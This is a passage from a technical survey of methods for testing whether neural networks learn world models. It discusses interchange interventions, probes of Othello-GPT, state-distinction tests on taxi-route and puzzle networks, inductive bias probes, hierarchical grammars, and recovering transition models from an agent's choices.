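For a walker in cell 2, the edit should change the prediction for a step right but not for a step left, where the gate makes no difference. A useful control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the random edit changes the prediction just as often, the network is probably reacting to damaged activations rather than to information about the gate.

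### Swapping the gate between two runs

An *interchange intervention* copies some of a network's activations from one run into another. It is the main experimental tool of causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, identifies which activations should correspond to each of its variables, and checks whether swapping a variable's value has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network.

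For the corridor, the algorithm could keep two variables, the cell and the gate, and look up the next cell in the transition table. Take two runs that start in cell 0 with the gate closed:

- Run A: left, right, right. The walker bumps into the wall and ends in cell 2 with the gate closed.
- Run B: press, left, right. The walker ends in cell 1 with the gate open.

The next action in both runs is "right".

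| What the network continues from | Next cell according to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Run A, unchanged | 2 |
| Run B, unchanged | 2 |
| Run A with the gate from run B | 3 |
| Run A with the cell and the gate from run B | 2 |
| Run B with the gate from run A | 2 |

Neither run leads to cell 3 on its own. If the network predicts cell 3 after the first swap, the copied activations have transferred the gate's open state but not the walker's position.

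*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of test pairs in which the network's answer after a swap matches the algorithm's:

IIA = (number of matching answers) / (number of swaps)

In the corridor, the gate affects the next cell only when the walker steps right from cell 2, so for most pairs a swap should leave the answer unchanged. A method that swapped nothing would therefore score well on this measure. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the pairs where the swap should change the answer.

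If the gate is spread over many neurons, there is no single neuron to swap. Geiger and colleagues' *distributed alignment search* learns a reversible function, φ, that concentrates the feature in a few coordinates. The experimenter applies φ to the activations of both runs, copies the chosen coordinates from one run to the other, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. Training adjusts φ and leaves the network unchanged, until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. In the original method, φ is linear and amounts to a rotation.

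### Othello-GPT

The best-known application of these methods is to Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to find out what a network could learn from game records alone. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it encloses in a line between two of the player's own. The network learned to predict the next legal move from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, without a board or rules. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to memorise them.

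*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for probes, reports that the released network predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions. The original researchers trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer were 88% to 98% accurate, but linear probes were only 76% to 79% accurate. When the researchers edited the activations to change the board that the probe read, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

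The successful probes were nonlinear, so the board state may have been computed by the probes rather than the network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With those labels, linear probes could read the board, and edits along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves as before.

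The change of labels matters because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same from either player's point of view. A disc is black if it is "mine" when black is to move, or "yours" when white is to move. No weighted sum with a cut-off can work out a disc's colour from "mine" and "black to move", just as none could tell whether exactly one of two corridor actions was a press. The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to detect a disc's colour rather than whether it was "mine" or "yours".

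*How High Is 0.6?* uses summaries of the move list to measure how much of the board a probe could read without any tracking of flips. The simplest summary contains only the move number and the square's position. The fullest adds whether anyone has played on the square, who did and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Only probe accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network has captured the flipping rule. On this test, the evidence for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

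*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to choose legal moves. Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could read which discs were flipping at each step, which fits this account. Later researchers found brittle rules of thumb, which fit it less well. Such a rule might connect a local pattern of discs with one legal move, and enough of these rules together could be right nearly all the time. The board probes cannot show how far the network relies on these rules, because local rules could also produce a mostly accurate board. The rules would be most likely to fail in rare positions, such as those where one move flips discs in several directions.

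An online *Case Study* of Othello-GPT lists further claims that it considers untested:

- that the network needs its board representation, which one could test by removing the representation and measuring what happens to the moves
- that stronger edits produce proportionally larger changes in the predictions
- that an edit changes only the predictions that depend on the board
- that the network can use the representation to reason about hypothetical boards

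The list is a useful agenda but not a reliable guide to the literature. The *Case Study* attributes the linear representation to the original paper and treats consistency across models as an open question. Later work summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the probing to several other language models.

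Most of this evidence concerns a world model in the weak sense, a representation of the current board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) examines the rules of the game by looking for signs of rule violations in the activations after the fifth layer. As well as linear probes, it uses sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to express activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. They can therefore find features that nobody thought to label.

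### Any algorithm can fit almost any network

Sutter and colleagues show that interventions, which were meant to overcome the weaknesses of probing, have a similar weakness. They prove that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that every layer preserves the whole input and that, for any desired output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

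In the corridor, for example, if every history leaves distinct activations, an unrestricted φ can identify the history, compute the gate's position from it and store that position in one coordinate. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that produce the required output, so the swap succeeds whether or not the network ever tracked the gate.

Such functions can be learned in practice. In one experiment, language models had to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a powerful nonlinear φ, the swaps worked perfectly on models of 31 to 410 million parameters with random weights, none of which could do the task. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear φ may miss features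 that the network encodes in other ways, but if φ is unrestricted, a successful swap doesn't show that the network implements the algorithm, and there is no principled way to choose a restriction in between.

One reply is to keep φ linear where there is reason to expect linear features. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The success of the linear φ roughly followed the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer nonlinear φ was almost perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally, and the linear φ sometimes did better than the model.

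Testing φ on new material is a more general safeguard. The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. The nonlinear φ failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. For the corridor, one could train φ on short runs and test it on long ones, then repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If the swaps work equally well in the untrained network, they are weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

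### Is the test circular?

A different objection, raised by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, is that using interventional consistency as proof of a world model risks assuming the conclusion. An intervention counts as successful if the agent adapts its behaviour sensibly to the altered state, which in their view amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. Richens and Everitt had already proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

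The charge of circularity doesn't seem fair to a well-designed experiment, which tests for consistency instead of assuming it. The corridor network, for example, may or may not predict cell 3 after the gate swap. The risk is greater with distributed alignment search, because training selects φ to make the swaps consistent. Consistency on the training pairs is then more or less guaranteed, and only new pairs can provide evidence. Reasoning can also become circular when a swap fails, because a researcher convinced that the network has a world model can always blame the choice of activations and search for a better one.

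Richens and colleagues' own method extracts the model from the agent's policy, without labels or access to activations. It therefore avoids another ambiguity of supervised probing, where it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two jointly. They acknowledge that their method could underestimate what an agent has learned if the agent has an accurate model but plans badly, and that a probe might succeed in such a case.

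### Features that a linear probe misses

A network may also encode a feature in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, it might represent an open gate by activating exactly one of two neurons, and a closed gate by activating both or neither. This is another pattern that no weighted sum with a cut-off can pick out, though the rest of the network might use it easily. Or the network might store the gate's position in one set of neurons when the walker is near the lever and in another set when the walker is near the gate. A single probe trained on all cells could then recover either encoding only approximately. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies with strong evidence that some networks encode certain features nonlinearly.

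A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. Before concluding that it is, one can train separate probes for different parts of the world, here one per cell, or try another description of the feature, as Nanda and colleagues did. A small nonlinear probe is also reasonable if one reports its description length alongside that of the same probe on random labels and on an untrained network. If all of these fail but the network still predicts correctly at the gate, its behaviour shows that it has the information somewhere and that the probes missed it.

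### When behaviour and activations disagree

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which a probe finds something that behaviour does not show. This single-author preprint studies a 30-million-parameter transformer that applies the same four layers repeatedly within one pass. The network's world consists of entities and the relations between them. A three-hop question names an entity and three relations, and the answer is the entity at the end of the chain. One version of the network received questions as strings of arbitrary symbols, and another as English-like sentences.

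The network with symbols needed 70 rounds of training to go from two-hop to three-hop questions, while the network with sentences needed 13,055. The sentence network then mastered four-hop questions in 8 more rounds. During the previous 13,055 rounds, it never answered more than 3 of 40 new four-hop questions correctly, and at the end of them it answered none correctly. Its answers showed no sign that it was about to master four-hop questions.

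Linear probes found some information about answers that the network could not yet give. For the sentence version, a probe identified the correct answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for both uniform guessing and an untrained network. A baseline that used only how often each answer occurs reached 4.8%, so the probe beat this baseline by less than one percentage point. The result was clearer for the symbol version, where the probe reached 10.2%, compared with 4.6% for both the untrained network and the frequency baseline. Lam-Muir stresses that a probe may use information that the network does not.

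The study cannot explain the sudden success on four-hop questions either. Repeating the probe throughout training would not reliably show whether the information builds up, because the probe only makes sense for questions that the network still gets wrong, and this set shrinks and changes as the network improves. A rising curve might reflect a better representation or merely a different set of questions. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that covered all 40 answers, but found none that lasted even two consecutive checkpoints, and so reported no curve. Finding out what training had changed would require causal interventions, which Lam-Muir leaves for later work.

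## Testing structural depth

Structural depth covers both how many states a network distinguishes and how many levels of hidden structure it has recovered, as a reader does when grouping letters into words and words into phrases. These need separate tests because the number of states is a poor guide to the number of levels. For example, a network tracking nested brackets needs a different state for each number of open brackets, so deeper nesting requires more states, even though one short rule generates them all.

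### Telling states apart by their futures

The standard way to count states comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. By the theorem, a finite set of states can describe a world if and only if its histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent histories, and the smallest such description has one state for each group. Any two of those states therefore have a *distinguishing sequence*, a series of steps that is possible from one but not from the other.

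In the corridor every action is always possible, so a continuation has to include the cells the walker sees. From cell 0, the shortest sequence that distinguishes an open gate from a closed one is three steps right, which ends in cell 3 only if the gate is open. From cell 2, one step right is enough.

Many tests check only next-step predictions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the world if it is exactly right, after every history, about which next steps are possible. Being nearly right is much weaker evidence. If the walker in the corridor acts at random, all 21 transitions occur equally often in the long run. A model that ignores the gate and always predicts that a step right from cell 2 leaves the walker there gets only one of them wrong. It is right 95.2% of the time, but it has merged three pairs of states.

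Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, which they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose a program ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible boards have no full column, so the program can't make an illegal move on them. Detecting its failure to track the state requires looking much further ahead. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, and some sequences do so only at the 30th move.

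### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare the distinguishing sequences of the network with those of the world. Let s₁ and s₂ be two histories that lead to states q₁ and q₂. The *boundary* between the states, B_W, is the set of continuations that are possible from q₁ but become impossible from q₂ at their last step. The network has a boundary of its own, B_m, made up of the continuations that it allows after s₁ but stops allowing after s₂ at the last step. Write D_W for all continuations that the world allows from q₁ but not from q₂, and D_m for those that the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

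boundary recall = |B_W ∩ D_m| / |B_W|

boundary precision = |B_m ∩ D_W| / |B_m|

Recall is the share of the real differences that the network respects. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

The *sequence distinction* test applies both measures to histories that lead to different states. Suppose the corridor's gate starts closed, and compare the histories "press" and "left". Both end in cell 0, but only "press" opens the gate. A network that doesn't track the gate might assign equal probability to ending in cell 2 or cell 3 after a step right from cell 2. It then allows the same continuations after both histories, so its recall is 0. The program for cumulative Connect-4 has a recall of 0 for every pair of boards.

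The *sequence compression* test uses two histories that lead to the same state. No real distinguishing sequence exists, so any that the network has is an error. Precision is 1 if the network has none and 0 otherwise. For example, pressing once and pressing three times both leave the gate open. A network that had learned only that a single press opens the gate would allow "right, right, right" to reach cell 3 after the first history but not after the second, so it would fail. The network that ignores the gate passes this test, so neither test is enough alone.

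A network gives almost every step some small probability, so the tester must choose a threshold below which a step counts as forbidden. Vafa and colleagues mostly use 1%. To test compression, they sample 30 complete continuations after the first history and check that every step in them also exceeds the threshold after the second history. The test is strict because a single failure gives the pair a score of 0. If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of containing a step that failed this check, about 45% of pairs would score 0.

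### The Manhattan taxi networks

The old and new tests can give very different results for the same network, as they did for those that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi directions. They trained a network with 89 million parameters on 2.9 million shortest routes (120 million tokens, or units of text). They also trained two networks with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 31 million routes that were shortest after random delays had been added to the streets (1.7 billion tokens) and the other on 91 million random walks (4.7 billion tokens).

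All three networks nearly always chose a legal turn, and 97% of the routes that the network trained on shortest routes took between new pairs of places were the shortest available. The table compares the three on the new tests and on routes where a random legal turn sometimes replaced the network's own choice.

| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
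|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with delays | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

When each detour was the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the random-walk network still produced valid routes 51% of the time at a 75% detour rate. More data alone does not explain its advantage. The network trained on delayed routes was the same size and processed more tokens in total, over five passes through its data, yet it did no better than the smallest network. Random walks visit unusual places and double back, so predicting them gives a network more practice at tracking its position.

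The random-walk network's weakness was compression. It passed the compression test for every state when the continuations were one step long, but for only half of the states when the test used full continuations.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes, kept the real intersections in place, and added real streets for as long as a route was legal. At the first illegal turn, their algorithm invented the street that would keep the rest of the route legal for longest. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they randomly corrupted legal routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, which suggested that random errors alone did not explain the flaws in the network's map.

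### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They represented each intersection by the network's average activations there, minus the average over all intersections. At the best layer, comparing new activations with these representations identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

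Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They picked rides that had just reached an intersection one move from the destination, and edited the activations to represent the taxi at another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 200 test scenes, the network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. When they inserted the representations of random intersections instead, it chose that move 8% of the time. The network had also captured streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and supplied a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

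The network drove badly because it stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger than it, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This happens especially when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Random corruption is probably a poor imitation of these errors, because they depend on where the taxi is and how long it has been driving.

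The compression test is vulnerable to the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both histories, so the failures arose during the continuations. Moving the destination further away while leaving the histories unchanged lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout the ride raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, but many failures remained.

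Vafa and colleagues were right that the network's behaviour was incoherent, but for the random-walk network this did not mean that the map inside was. A low compression score can come from losing one's place on a long route as well as from treating one state as two. Reporting the score separately for short and long continuations would help to tell these apart. The networks trained on shortest routes do seem to lack a good map. The same method identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections reliably in them. (The earlier probe did much better on these networks, but it was a trained classifier and its score was an average over rides, not a count of intersections.)

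### Longer training and other objectives

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours. Insufficient training therefore caused part of the original failure.

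Teoh and colleagues argue that a transformer has little need to compress its history, because it can attend to any earlier token. They added a training objective in which the network must predict its next activations from its current ones and the next token. This raised compression to 0.71 and detour success to 95%.

They also measured how compact the activations were, using the *effective rank*. If σᵢ are the singular values of a matrix of activations, which show how much the activations spread along each of its main directions, and pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, then

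effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the spread is equal in k directions and zero elsewhere, the effective rank is k. The effective rank was 160.1 for the ordinary transformer and 52.7 with the new objective. A low rank is evidence of a rich world model only if the network also distinguishes states well, since a network that had lost most of the states would also have a low rank.

Compression did not reliably predict detour success in these networks. JTP, an objective that trains a network to predict several tokens at once, halved compression to 0.32 but slightly raised detour success, to 87%. Multi-token prediction, another such objective, barely changed compression (0.64) but matched the best detour result. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction improved compression on the taxi data,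 so its effect on compression may depend on the training set-up.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, whose internals the previous section described. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. The two had looked similar on older tests. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' own, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5%. Champions play a narrow range of good moves, so, as with shortest routes, a network can predict them without learning how unusual moves would change the board.

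Vafa and colleagues tested large language models with puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because both put A in the middle. A model that accepts "B is in seat 1" as possible after one clue should accept it after the other.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats, but it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Across eight models, compression ranged from 0.08 for Llama-2 (70B) to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). The paper's text gives 40% as the upper limit, but its table contradicts this. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, so a slip in the reasoning would count as a failure to recognise the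 state.

### The threshold and other assumptions

The choice of threshold matters more than one might hope. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another produces a compression error at the usual setting, although the two predictions hardly differ. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests on smaller samples with four thresholds:

| Threshold | Random walks, compression | Random walks, recall | Shortest routes, compression | Shortest routes, recall |
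|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

A low threshold allows nearly everything, which improves compression but eventually makes recall very poor. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. This is convincing for the network trained on shortest routes, whose recall never exceeds 0.29, but less so for the random-walk network, which scores poorly at 1% and fairly well at 0.01%. Reports should therefore give these scores across the full range of thresholds.

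The tests need a reference world that is known, finite and free of randomness. Suppose the corridor's lever works only 90% of the time. If the gate starts closed, one press leaves it open with a probability of 90%, and two presses with a probability of 18%. The walker could get through or be stopped after either history, so a test that checks only what is possible treats the two as the same. Distinguishing them would require comparing probabilities.

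### Learning new tasks from a few examples

A network might track the state well enough to predict the next step but not use it for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an *inductive bias probe*. This method retrains copies of the whole network on small new tasks and examines how they generalise, rather than probing activations as its name might suggest.

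For the corridor, one would flip a coin for each of the seven states to label it 0 or 1, then train a copy of the network on a few labelled histories. The procedure is repeated with fresh coin flips and a fresh copy each time. If the network organises histories by state, its answers on new histories should agree whenever the state is the same, and should be free to differ when it isn't. With φ(x) for the state that history x leads to, and m(x) for a retrained copy's answer, the two scores are

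R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same label to histories that share a state, and D-IB whether it gives different labels to histories that don't. Two different states get the same label half the time by chance, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. The scores depend only on which histories share a state, so they don't change if an Othello disc is described as "mine" instead of "black", a choice that did change the results of linear probes.

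They retrained each network on 100 datasets of 100 examples. Their worlds included a row of five positions, where the network sees only the moves, and Othello. Two random Othello games that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by comparing which moves each game contained. To rule this out, they used only openings that reordered the same ten moves.

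| Network | Row, R-IB | Row, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Every network in the first five rows of the table always chose a legal move on the line of five positions, but the transformer's scores there were mediocre. The other designs, which update a running summary of the past, did better. On Othello, learning to predict moves left the transformer's R-IB unchanged but made it worse at distinguishing boards, lowering its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624.

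This is probably because the networks group together boards with the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one network to draw the board, the board it drew was often wrong but had exactly the right legal moves. In all five designs, answers for two different boards were more alike if the boards had the same legal moves. A corridor network that grouped states by what could happen next would treat open and closed gates as the same in cells 0 and 1 but distinguish them in cell 2.

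A network can group states this way and still keep the finer distinctions. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi network also had similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns, but nearly all of them could still be told apart. The grouping helped, because a network that confuses two such intersections still picks a legal turn. A smaller version of the network seemed to learn the groups first and then learn to separate the intersections within each group.

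### Planets without gravity

The inductive bias probe also works for worlds with continuous states. Vafa and colleagues compare the retrained copies with an "oracle", a simple learner that has access to the true state. They check whether the copies give similar outputs for pairs of inputs when the oracle's outputs are similar. They tested a 109-million-parameter transformer trained on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, where Newtonian mechanics defines the state as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), but on new tasks it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

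They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of these formulas, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle.

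*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the transformer received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for nearby places. It learned this only roughly, and a network can hardly compute gravity without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with noise added so that small errors would not build up.

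What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received as input. With the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only the last two, they recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The long-context networks' representations therefore resemble Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while those of the short-context networks resemble Newton's explanation of orbits by forces.

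This evidence comes from linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe. It needs a control because the central mass was the same in every simulation, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, and a linear probe might partly recover it even from an untrained network. Even so, the Kepler-like networks show that a network can fail a test against Newton's state and still have learned some structure, because the choice of reference world determines which structure the test can find. These networks also predicted better over long periods.

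### Levels of hidden structure

To test for levels, researchers generate data from a hierarchy that they have written themselves. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that replace hidden symbols with other symbols until only visible ones are left. A very small one is:

- A becomes BC or CB
- Z becomes BB or CC
- B becomes ab or ba
- C becomes aa or bb

A can expand into BC and then into "abaa", and it can also produce seven other four-letter strings. A network receives only the letters and must classify the string as coming from A or Z. Above the letters are two hidden levels, with B or C for each pair of letters and A or Z for the whole string.

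*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of grammars like this one with a fixed number of levels and randomly chosen rules. Deep networks trained on it developed internal representations that stayed the same when a group of symbols, such as "ab", was replaced with an equivalent group, such as "ba".

That finding suggests a way to count levels. For a layer with activations h and a level ℓ of the hierarchy, one can compute

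r(ℓ) = E‖h(x) − h(x₌)‖² / E‖h(x) − h(x≠)‖²

where x₌ is the string after swapping a group at level ℓ for an equivalent one, and x≠ is the string after swapping it for a group with a different meaning. A ratio near 0 means that the layer ignores differences that don't matter at that level but keeps those that do, much as a network must to pass both the compression and distinction tests. If a network has recovered only the pairs, swapping "ab" for "ba" will leave some layer almost unchanged, but swapping BC for CB will not. The denominator should be reported too, because a layer that keeps almost nothing will produce a meaningless ratio.

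A network can give correct answers without having found the levels. In the small grammar, A produces exactly the strings with an odd number of b's, so a network could classify every string correctly by tracking whether the number of b's so far is odd or even, without dividing the string into pairs. It could track the corridor's gate from the presses in the same way. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this parity task as a special case of a variant of the Random Hierarchy Model in which no single visible symbol gives any clue to the hidden symbol above it. The ordinary model's random rules do leave such clues, so success there may depend on correlations that another hierarchy of the same depth would lack.

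In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) set networks the harder task of generating new strings from a grammar. The strings could be hundreds of tokens long, and a short stretch could fit several different parses. Parsing them requires solving many short stretches and combining the results. GPT-type networks learned these grammars accurately. BERT and similar networks, which learn by filling gaps in a text, did less well when the nesting was very deep. Linear probes could also recover the grammar's hidden symbols from the GPT-type networks' activations, so these networks seem to represent the hierarchy as well as produce strings that obey it.

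Natural languages have less regular hierarchies than the Random Hierarchy Model. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), which compares transformers with convolutional networks, explains that probabilistic context-free grammars are in general too complicated to analyse mathematically. Researchers accept a rigid hierarchy because it lets them derive results. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) relaxes this hierarchy by allowing rules of different lengths. The starting position of each group is then no longer fixed in advance, and the same string can have two parse trees that lead to different classes.

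In all these tests, the researcher knows the true hierarchy. Nobody knows it for English, so researchers can only compare how an ordinary language model groups words with a linguist's parse trees. Linguists disagree about those trees, so a low score might mean only that the model groups words differently from the linguist who drew them.

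## Testing causal reach

A test of causal reach should separately measure how accurately a model predicts the effect of a single action and how many steps later it can still trace that effect.

### Accuracy and distance

Suppose the walker in the corridor stands in cell 0 with the gate closed. It either presses the lever or bumps into the left-hand wall, and then goes right three times.

| Steps after the first action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
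|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell seen if the walker pressed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cell seen if it bumped the wall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The lever press has no visible effect until three steps later, so a shorter test cannot distinguish a model that has captured the lever from one that hasn't. Average accuracy also does little to distinguish them. The gate-ignoring model from the previous section is right about 95.2% of the time, but it makes the same predictions after a press as after a bump, no matter how many steps ahead it predicts.

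A direct test compares pairs of predictions. For two first actions followed by the same plan, one can compute

effect(k) = distance between p(oₜ₊ₖ | press, plan) and p(oₜ₊ₖ | left, plan)

where oₜ₊ₖ is what the walker sees k steps after the first action. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. The true effect here is 0, 0, 0 and then 1, and a model has the reach to capture it if its own values follow the same pattern. Imagine a network that always gives 10% of its probability to a wrong cell but does register the press. Its effect at the third step would be at least 0.8. It is less accurate than the gate-ignoring model on most single steps, but it has more reach.

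High one-step accuracy guarantees some causal reach if it holds everywhere. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a model's next-state probabilities are always within ε of the true values, its probability for any outcome over n steps is off by at most nε. With ε = 0.01, a 20-step prediction is off by at most 0.2. But ε is the largest one-step error, not the average, and for the gate-ignoring model it is 1.

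### Recovering transitions from an agent's choices

Unlike a simulator, which outputs predictions, an agent outputs only actions. The method of Richens and colleagues works out transition probabilities from those actions. It requires an agent that sees the whole state and accepts goals written in a formal language, and a world with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The corridor meets these conditions if the walker can see the gate and each press of the lever works only with probability P.

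The experimenter gives the agent an either-or goal about ten attempts to open a closed gate. It can

- first step left, and then have the gate open on at most k of the ten attempts, or
- first step right, and then have it open on more than k of them.

After each success, the agent has to close the gate again before the next attempt. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome. Its first action shows which one it chose. If P is 0.7, the probabilities are:

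| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As the experimenter raises k, a perfect agent switches from stepping right to stepping left at k = 7, so the estimate of P is 7/10. In general the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is close to the average.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues say that an agent has a failure rate of at most d if it reaches every goal with at least (1 − d) times the best possible probability. In this example, an agent with d = 0.1 still has to switch at 7, because switching earlier or later would sometimes mean choosing an option with less than 0.9 times the best possible probability of success. An agent with d = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

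The *goal depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals that an agent must achieve in order. The first action is one sub-goal, and each attempt adds two (returning to the right state and pressing, then getting the required result), so ten attempts have a depth of 21. A failure rate of d can move the switch by at most 1/√(1 − d) standard deviations from the average number of successes. This leads to the bound

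error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))]

For P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and a depth of n = 51, the error is at most about 0.105. Halving it takes roughly four times the depth. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (d = 0.9) has the same error bound if it does so at a depth of 451.

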